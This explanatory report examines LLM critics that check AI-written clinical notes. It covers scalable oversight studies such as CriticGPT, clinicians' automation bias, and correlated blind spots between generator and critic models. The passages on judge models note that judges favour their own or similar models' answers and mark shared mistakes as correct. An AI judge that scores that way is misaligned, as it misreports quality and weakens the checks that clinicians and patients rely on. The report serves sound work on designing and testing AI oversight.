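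The critics found fewer problems on average in notes with better ratings, but the correlation was only −0.15, so their results account for about 2% of the variation in the notes' ranking. When clinicians complained about a particular problem, the critic for that problem did not reliably find more of it. The critics may have been wrong, but ratings are also a poor test of accuracy. A clinician might give a low rating to an accurate note with an annoying layout, or a high one to a note with an error that nobody noticed.

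Gupta and colleagues also planted 11 kinds of defect in 40 public notes written by clinicians. The critics detected the altered passages at a median rate of 95%. But in real notes where clinicians had marked misplaced text, the critics for that problem found only 13% of it, and 24% of their flags were correct. The team suggests that a single planted sentence is easier to find than the misplacements clinicians usually mark, such as a plan mixed into an assessment.

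Narrower questions reduced the false alarms. When one prompt asked about misplaced text in general, the critic caught every planted defect but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes, for a Youden's J (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) of 0.30. Asking separately about each pair of sections, such as whether part of the plan appeared under the patient's history, raised J to 0.72. When the team put equal effort into both kinds of prompt, the narrower prompts' advantage in J shrank to between 0.19 and 0.26.

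Clinicians wrote the 40 notes, so the notes provide a human comparison that the three-scribe audit lacks. To find errors, clinicians compared every sentence with the transcript, at first without seeing the critics' output. Someone who could see that output then settled the disagreements. In the final results, 32 of the 40 notes contained at least one hallucination, and all 40 left out facts from the conversation. An error rate for AI notes is therefore weak evidence of whether a scribe makes documentation worse, unless the same critics also check notes written by people.

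Suki ran its critics on finished notes to evaluate its product, and clinicians did not see the flags before signing. TORTUS corrects live notes automatically, according to *Hardening The Shell*. Composo also had a critic in production when Fox and colleagues ran their omission tests. These examples do not show what share of real errors the critics catch in live notes, or how often they flag correct text. To measure this, clinicians would have to label a random sample of live notes, including notes that the critic had passed, without seeing the flags.

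A hospital could run the public audit program from *One note in three* on its own consultations, but it would need permission to send complete transcripts to two model providers. It would also need a large sample. With 115 notes, the 95% interval for the error rate ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

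## What happens when clinicians see the flags

A flag protects a patient only if a doctor reads it and corrects the note. The expectation that flags will help comes from scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI output that they could not check well unaided. This research assumes that confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one. For example, a doctor might have to search the whole record to find the error in "continued on warfarin", but only has to read one line to confirm it once a critic shows the cardiology entry.

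### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at OpenAI on summaries of stories and articles. They trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. Labellers then read a summary and listed as many flaws as they could, consulting the original passage only as needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

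Labellers might adopt bad suggestions, so a longer list of flaws would not show that critiques helped them. The team therefore had people write some misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers who worked alone found that flaw 27% of the time, and those who were shown critiques found it 45% of the time. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the critiques written by unassisted labellers to be valid, and 71% of those written by assisted labellers.

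Labellers who had the model's help submitted more critiques, but the percentage that were valid barely changed. Valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, the kind of error that is hardest for clinical critics to detect. However, each summary answered a specific question about the passage, which probably made missing content easier to notice than it is in a visit note.

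Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of the altered code. The team used these ratings to train a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

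Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These human-critic teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than people alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms, though they missed some. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. It also reports that other trainers preferred the teams' critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

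McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low. The two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those CriticGPT flagged. CriticGPT evidently caught errors that the first contractor had missed, but about three quarters of its flags led to no substantial change in rating.

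### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later studied what a critic should show the person who reads its flags. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and compared it with online workers on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual workers averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among several workers reached 80.6%.

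The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the team measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when people judged those sentences and the checker judged the rest.

The team then gave workers different forms of help with the hard sentences. Workers who saw the checker's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much. Workers who saw only search results and quotations did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. With that help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that the majority vote was right on about 85% of the hard sentences. A clinical note usually has one reader, so there would be no majority vote.

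The improvement also faded as the workers gained experience. Evidence alone stopped helping, and help that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate. A hospital that tests a critic for one afternoon could therefore get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

For the warfarin sentence, these results favour showing the cardiology entry beside the draft without the label "contradicted". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater "spoon-fed" with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. But a quotation without a verdict takes longer to interpret, and the workers in the experiment were not specialists. A critic also cannot flag an omission neutrally, because showing the penicillin allergy implies that the note should mention it.

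### What clinicians catch on their own

Scalable oversight mainly concerns work that is too difficult for the people who supervise it. Any doctor can recognise that a note should mention a penicillin allergy, and the transcript that contains it is available, but the doctor lacks the time to compare them. At the pace of the clinicians in *VeriFact*, checking one 29-sentence summary would take more than an hour.

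Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did roughly as well on omissions as on objective errors. The PcMED Project reports a similar result, which may come from the same experiment.

The similar rates for the two kinds of error matter when choosing a critic, because most of the critics that Fox and colleagues tested were much better at finding wrong statements than omissions. A hospital that installed one of these would help its doctors find wrong statements but leave them to find most omissions unaided. Fox and colleagues call the comparison between people and models only indicative, because the texts and tasks differed.

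*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. The answers cover only errors the doctors noticed, so they can't show how many remained.

Drafts also don't always save time that a doctor could spend on checking. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In pilots with real messages, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen. A critic that adds several minutes to each message could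 cancel out any time saved.

### Three readers and 75 reviews

In a small randomised experiment, Bedi and colleagues tested whether flags help clinicians. They used CARE, which sets its thresholds using labelled documents. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 visit notes or hospital courses. CARE displayed flags in 37 of the 75 reviews. In each review, the clinician read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary.

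The main result was coverage, the share of omissions in GPT-5's reference labels that either the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged. Coverage was 50.4% without flags and 79.0% with them. Reviews took an average of 11.4 minutes without flags and 11.3 minutes with them.

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the reader ignored it. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the readers highlighted another 22.3% that it had not flagged. The readers highlighted 60.3% in total, so 38.0% were both flagged and highlighted.

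| Share of labelled omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the reader | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by CARE but not highlighted | – | 18.7% |
| Reported coverage | 50.4% | 79.0% |

Nearly two thirds of the 28.6-point gain therefore consists of omissions that the readers did not highlight. Coverage could have risen just as much even if they had ignored every flag. If readers had still found 50.4% of the omissions and the flags had independently covered 56.7%, combined coverage would have been about 79%.

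The readers' own detection is a better measure of whether the flags helped them. It rose by 9.9 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). This measure may also understate what readers noticed, because they might see no reason to highlight a sentence that CARE had already marked.

| Reader | Own detection without flags | Own detection with flags | Coverage with flags |
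|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| Second | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 33% | 68% |

The differences between readers were much larger than the effect of the flags on any of them. Three readers are too few to estimate how much a typical clinician would gain.

The edited summaries do not clearly show that the flags helped. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of them, and editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Readers removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when CARE was on and 47% when it was off. But with CARE on, they changed 51% of the hallucinated sentences it had flagged and 58% of those it had missed. If the flags had caused the extra corrections, the rate should have been higher for the flagged sentences. The software did not record whether readers accepted each flag, and no clinician scored the final summaries.

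Readers saw an average of 25 omission flags per review, of which only 17.7% matched GPT-5's labels. They still highlighted about half of the flagged sentences. They may have accepted flags too readily, but GPT-5's labels also seem to reflect a narrower standard than theirs, since only 15.2% of the sentences that readers highlighted without seeing flags matched those labels.

The unchanged review time is encouraging, but 11 minutes is a long time to spend on a summary. At that rate, a doctor with 20 summaries to sign would need almost four hours. A doctor with one minute per summary has no time for a full search, so they might gain more from flags, or they might not open them at all. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE than the paper's other tests used, so CARE's published error limits don't apply to the flags these readers saw.

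### A critic of clinical decisions in Nairobi

The closest evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its critic, AI Consult, checks the clinician's decisions and documentation, not text written by a model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Whenever a clinician finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviewed the visit so far. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could ignore. A red alert opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

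Independent physicians then rated visits from the written records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

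The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller records instead of better care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where the two are especially hard to tell apart. Staff from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study.

Errors were also far more common at Penda than in machine-written notes. The published reductions imply the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and treatment errors in about 55%. A critic with the same accuracy would therefore have much higher precision there than on sentences in a scribe's note.

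An earlier version of Penda's AI Consult ran only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic, which created a risk of too many alerts. During testing, the tool raised red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not fill without changing how they documented visits. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another check, and so another alert, before the clinician had finished typing.

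The team fixed the first problem mostly by adding examples of red-alert cases to the prompt, and the second in the software. Korom and colleagues report that when the threshold was too low, the overuse of alerts was immediately apparent, and that clinicians may then begin to ignore them. In an early design, the advice also came too late. It arrived when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, and by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

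The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Over the study, the share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some errors before the tool flagged them. A critic of scribe notes would not have this benefit, because what doctors learn from its flags does not change what the generator writes.

### When a flag is wrong or missing

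A doctor who acts on a false flag can introduce an error. If a critic flags a correct ramipril dose because the patient quoted an old one, a doctor who trusts the flag would replace the correct dose with the old one. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to stop checking where it raises no alert.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors follow wrong advice. The study tested a diagnostic assistant, not a critic of text. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in some, chosen at random. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they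 could not.

The hidden suggestions are an important control because doctors and models make some of the same errors independently. Without that control, all of the 55.8% could have looked like automation bias. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Even with the wrong suggestions included, the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis in the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%.

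Frequent false flags can lead doctors to dismiss all flags, including correct ones. Penda tried to avoid this problem, which is known as alert fatigue. Even without alert fatigue, doctors can fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

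The harm from silence is harder to observe. A doctor may check the flagged sentences and skim the rest, on the assumption that the critic has approved it. If the critic flags a share *d* of the errors, and the doctor corrects a share *a* of the flagged errors and a share *u* of the unflagged ones, then

share of errors corrected = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

The table assumes that a doctor catches 30% of errors without a critic, in line with Biro and colleagues' result, and corrects 90% of the errors that a critic flags.

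| Errors the critic flags | Doctor reads the rest as before (*u* = 30%) | Doctor reads half as well (*u* = 15%) | Doctor stops reading the rest (*u* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 34% | 23% |
| 40% | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| 60% | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 84% | 83% | 81% |

A doctor who stops reading unflagged text corrects fewer errors with a critic that flags 25% of errors than with no critic. Fox and colleagues' pipeline flagged roughly that share of omissions. A critic that flags 40% would still help this doctor. But if a doctor who finds half of the errors alone relied entirely on that critic's flags, the share corrected would fall from 50% to 36%. Careful readers therefore have the most to lose from relying only on flags. The figures in the column for unchanged reading are also too high if the critic tends to miss the same errors as the doctor.

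Experiments with medical images suggest that this harm is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A missed cancer resembles an unflagged omission in a note, since in both cases the reader sees no mark where one is needed. In another trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had learned about AI's limitations, so training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The review treats these findings as tentative because they come from single studies or studies with limited designs.

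AI support can still help overall. In a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening, also covered by the review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, though they might have been if radiologists had relied too much on the AI when it flagged nothing.

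CARE's three readers showed no sign of reading unflagged text less carefully. They highlighted about 51% of the omissions that CARE had not flagged, almost exactly the share they found when CARE was off. But they were told to look for omissions, had 11 minutes per review, and knew as co-authors that CARE could miss things. A doctor who signs notes between appointments may behave differently. A hospital could test this by hiding a random selection of flags and comparing how often doctors correct those errors with how often they correct similar errors when the critic is off.

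Such a test would need repeating, because habits can change with long use. One colonoscopy study in the same review found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of randomised groups, so something else may have caused the drop. If critics have a similar effect on how doctors read notes, doctors at a hospital that switched one off could catch fewer errors than they did before it was introduced.

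## Errors that the generator and the critic both miss

A doctor who acts on every flag can still sign a wrong note, because the critic doesn't flag every error. When the critic accepts an error made by the generator, the doctor sees an unmarked sentence that appears to have been checked. The two models have a shared blind spot if they both miss the error for the same reason rather than by chance. The reason may be similar training, a faulty source or missing context. Switching to a critic from another model family mainly helps when the reason is similar training.

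### Three ways to make the same mistake

Suppose a doctor tells a patient whose blood potassium is too high to "stay off the LoSalt", a British salt substitute made mostly of potassium chloride. The generator drafts this as "Advised low-salt diet", which could lead the next clinician to recommend a salt substitute like LoSalt. A generator that has rarely met the brand name could mistake it for ordinary English, and a critic trained on similar text could accept the draft as a fair paraphrase. A critic from another model family might recognise the brand and catch the error.

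Suppose a doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for itching, and the speech recognition software writes "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug. The generator copies the name from the transcript. The critic finds the same name there and labels the claim supported, which is correct given the evidence it has. A critic from a different model family would read the same transcript. At best, it might notice that a blood pressure drug is an odd treatment for itching, if its prompt allows it to question the source. Errors in patient records spread in a similar way. If a clinician once typed "right nephrectomy" for a patient who had lost the left kidney, and colleagues copied the line into later notes, a critic that searches the record will find a dozen entries that agree with the draft.

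Missing context can lead the generator and the critic to make the same error. For example, if neither receives the cardiology entry showing that a man stopped taking warfarin, both will conclude that he still takes it. Supplying the missing entry would help, but adding a consistency check or using another model family would not.

In a study outside medicine, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much context matters to a critic by giving three judge models the same texts with and without the source. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On one collection of labelled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of correct claims left unflagged) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so every judge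 did better with the source than any judge did without it.

In one of their examples, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge model given only this answer found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range. The judge in the warfarin case also lacks the material it needs to find the error, although there the generator lacks it too.

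### What correlation does to the arithmetic

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for checkers whose misses are correlated:

share that both miss = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

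Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the miss rates of the generator and the critic, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.25, the share of errors that both miss is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or about 3.3%. This share can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates, so here it is at most 10%.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Of the errors the first misses, share the second also misses |
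|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

A critic's job is to catch errors that something else has missed, so its miss rate on those errors matters most. A critic that misses one error in ten overall would miss one in three of those that a moderately similar checker had missed. The generator is also a kind of checker, since it tends to write what it would accept. A detection rate measured on planted errors, or on another model's errors, may therefore be higher than the critic's rate on the drafts it will actually read.

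A checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence. Suppose a hospital replaces the second checker with one from another model family. The correlation drops to 0.15, but the new checker misses 20% of errors, so the share of errors that both checkers miss rises from 3.3% to 3.8%. If the hospital instead chooses a checker that misses only 5% of errors, that share falls from 3.3% to 2.1%, with the correlation still at 0.25.

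### Why repeated checks reach a limit

Running the same critic several times catches some extra errors, but each pass catches fewer than the one before. Suppose a critic can never catch 20 out of 100 errors and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others on every pass. On average, 60 errors remain after the first pass, 40 after the second, 30 after the third and 22 or 23 after the fifth. Someone who assumed that every pass would catch 40% of the remaining errors, as the first did, would predict about eight after five passes.

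Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves that this happens whenever some errors are harder for the critic than others. The errors that survive a pass are disproportionately those that the critic tends to accept, so the next pass faces a harder set. If π is the share of errors that the critic can ever catch and *p* is the share of items that are correct at the start, then the share of accepted items that are correct cannot rise above

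*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − π))

With *p* = 0.9 and π = 0.8, the limit is 0.978. Of 1,000 claims, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, and repeated checking can remove at most 80 of the wrong ones. That leaves 920 claims, of which 900 are correct. The formula assumes that the critic never rejects a correct claim and that the software discards every claim the critic flags. If a doctor corrected the 80 flagged claims instead, 980 of the 1,000 would be correct, but the same 20 errors would remain.

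At the hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found, a critic with π = 0.8 would leave about one hallucination in every 12 notes, no matter how many times it ran. Real critics also reject correct claims, and extra passes add more false alarms. Han shows that many repeats can even do harm. This happens if correct claims that the critic almost always accepts are rarer than errors that it almost always accepts, because the checks then remove correct claims faster than wrong ones.

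The limit is hard to measure. With ten verdicts on each error, an error that the critic catches one time in 50 usually looks the same as one that it never catches. The repeated runs in the study of cardiology guidelines don't reveal the limit either, because the study counted only hallucinations that at least one run had flagged. Han argues that a test has to use the generator's own errors, because a critic can be excellent at catching other errors and still miss these.

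### Evidence from exams, software and true-or-false claims

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The paper also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

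Having the same developer explained little of the models' agreement on wrong answers. It raised agreement by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. A hospital that buys the best generator and the best critic from two developers may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than it expects.

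Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This bias overlaps with self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own output.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the preference extends to any model that resembles the judge. They measured resemblance as

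similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Nine judges then marked free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge and reasoning test, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers by a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

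In one study, judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

The judges in these experiments had to rely on what they already knew. A critic that compares a draft with a transcript relies less on its own knowledge, so the results apply more to errors like the LoSalt one than to a wrong dose that the transcript contradicts. This may be why, in Ghafouri's study of agents working in patients' records, the critics' apparent leniency towards models from their own family disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault.

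Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, set a task closer to a critic's work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by either |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The 14-point gain from adding a second family may have occurred partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The weakest reviewer from another family, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors using Korean keywords, and many of Claude's comments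 were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

The two reviewers' misses also overlapped. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54, so the correlation was about 0.31, close to the 0.25 in the arithmetic above. Reviewers from a different model family also raised false alarms of their own. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these said that a real feature or tool did not exist. A clinical critic with older training data could wrongly flag a new drug in the same way.

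Gorbett and colleagues tested the value of drawing models from different families most directly. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and five collections of true and false statements covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews. To compare families, they trained probes instead of relying on the models' written verdicts. Probes are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true.

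| Probe | Pair of models | Correlation of errors | False statements that both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the share of false statements that both models accepted. Correlation accounts for only about half of that share, and the models' individual error rates account for the rest. Two families had just one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, mixing families reduced shared errors by about one point with one probe and not at all with the other.

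Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Who developed two models is therefore a poor guide to how well they will work together, and a hospital would learn more by testing the pair on its own notes. Written verdicts might also give different results from probes, and none of the statements came from clinical drafts.

### What clinical studies add

The clinical evidence is much more limited. Bedi and colleagues simulated one kind of shared blind spot in CARE, their system for setting flag thresholds. GPT-5 had labelled the hallucinations used for calibration and GPT-5-mini was the critic, so the two probably shared some weaknesses. The researchers removed the labels from hallucinations that the critic had scored as supported, recalibrated the threshold, and then used the original labels to measure failures, for which the limit was 15%.

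| Summaries | Failure rate with all labels | Failure rate with the critic's own misses hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Hospital courses | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Radiology impressions | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Private discharge summaries | 12.8% | 27.1% |
| Research abstracts | 6.8% | 6.6% |

The failure rate exceeded the limit on three of the five datasets and was nearly twice the limit on discharge summaries. The calibration could not correct for errors missing from its answer key, so the resulting threshold let them through. The test was deliberately pessimistic and concerned the labeller and the critic. Because Llama wrote the summaries, the test does not show how often a critic misses errors made by a generator from its own model family.

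Clinicians' labels give limited evidence of how much the models' errors overlap. Clinicians found hallucinations in 19 visit-note sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as supported. GPT-5-mini gave seven of these sentences a perfect support score in all five of its readings. It gave the other 12 a lower score at least once, so even a smaller model from the same developer did not simply repeat GPT-5's mistakes. The researchers recommend calibrating on clinicians' labels rather than GPT-5's.

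Reviews of the field often state the risk more firmly than this evidence allows. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and warned that a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT text whose errors both models fail to recognise. They cite no data from those studies for this warning, only another review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which bases the same argument on the reasoning that models with the same training data have the same gaps in their knowledge. In that second review, GPT models were judges in 36 of 49 studies and the only judges in 27. These counts show how much researchers rely on one model family, but not how many errors were missed as a result.

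Ghafouri found that critics from several developers mostly missed the same planted faults, which is more direct evidence, though narrow. Neither that study nor the audit of three commercial scribes, which used a panel drawn from two model families, varied the families of the generator and the critic while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did so would settle the question for clinical notes.

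### When the clinician misses the same error too

The doctor who signs the note is the last checker, so it also matters whether the doctor and the critic miss the same errors. Both could miss the doubled ramipril dose, for example. A critic that catches only errors the doctor would have noticed anyway adds little, even if its detection rate is high.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a diagnostic model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model. A clinician would first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and the model would then work from the same information. Reviewers would score both against a reference standard and sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

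In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is about twice that, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.10. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation multiplies the small number of errors that two independent checkers would share.

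The authors suggest, as an example, that a hospital should reject a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the expected figure, and should adjudicate more cases or restrict the model's use if the confidence interval includes 1.2. By their own calculation, even a model whose errors were independent of the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital could still use a smaller audit to find the kinds of case that both the model and the clinician get wrong.

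People and models probably make some of the same errors, even though they go wrong in different ways. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are harder for everyone. In breast screening, for example, cancers that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. However, a comparison on 2,133 written cases found that models' errors were more similar to each other than to physicians' errors. A person who has time to check may therefore be a better second checker than another model.

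Clinicians and models can also lose their independence when they work together. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, a model that saw the clinician's diagnoses first repeated all of them 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. For notes, this suggests running the critic on the original draft, before the doctor's edits can influence it. The same four-way count would work for notes if clinicians proofread a sample of drafts without seeing the critic's flags and the critic checked the same drafts. No hospital appears to have published such a count for diagnosis or notes.

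### Remedies and what each can reach

A critic from another model family is the easiest remedy to install, since it may require only a different model with the same prompt. It can reduce errors that come from similar training, but the general studies suggest that the gain is modest, and a weaker critic could cancel it. A hospital should therefore compare candidate critics by the share of the generator's errors that each one misses. If two critics miss the same share, the hospital has no reason to prefer the one from another family.

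Checking a note against a different source can catch errors that no change of model can. A critic could compare the note with the recording, which might reveal that the doctor said "hydroxyzine", or with the electronic prescription, which would show which drug the pharmacy received. Han recommends changing the evidence source or the type of input for this reason, but the argument is theoretical, and Han's experiments used simulated data. Alternative sources can also be wrong. A second speech recogniser may mistranscribe the same mumbled word, and a medication list may still contain a drug that the patient stopped months ago.

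Extra material may do the critic little harm if it includes the right passages. Kumar and colleagues found that mixing the true source with ten irrelevant documents lowered a judge's recall by only two to five points. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its recall. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document was much worse, and raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In a hospital, the wrong document could be an old discharge summary or another patient's letter.

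A critic that lacks the right source should not rewrite notes automatically. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. A critic that had only the admission note could similarly introduce an error by changing a correct "apixaban" back to "warfarin".

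Checks that use no language model share no training with the generator. A simple rule could flag any physical examination in a note for a telephone appointment, and another could compare each drug and dose with the prescription. In Ghafouri's study, rules caught faults that a panel of critics had missed. But rules catch only the errors their designers anticipated, and mistakes in the data they read can make their results wrong.

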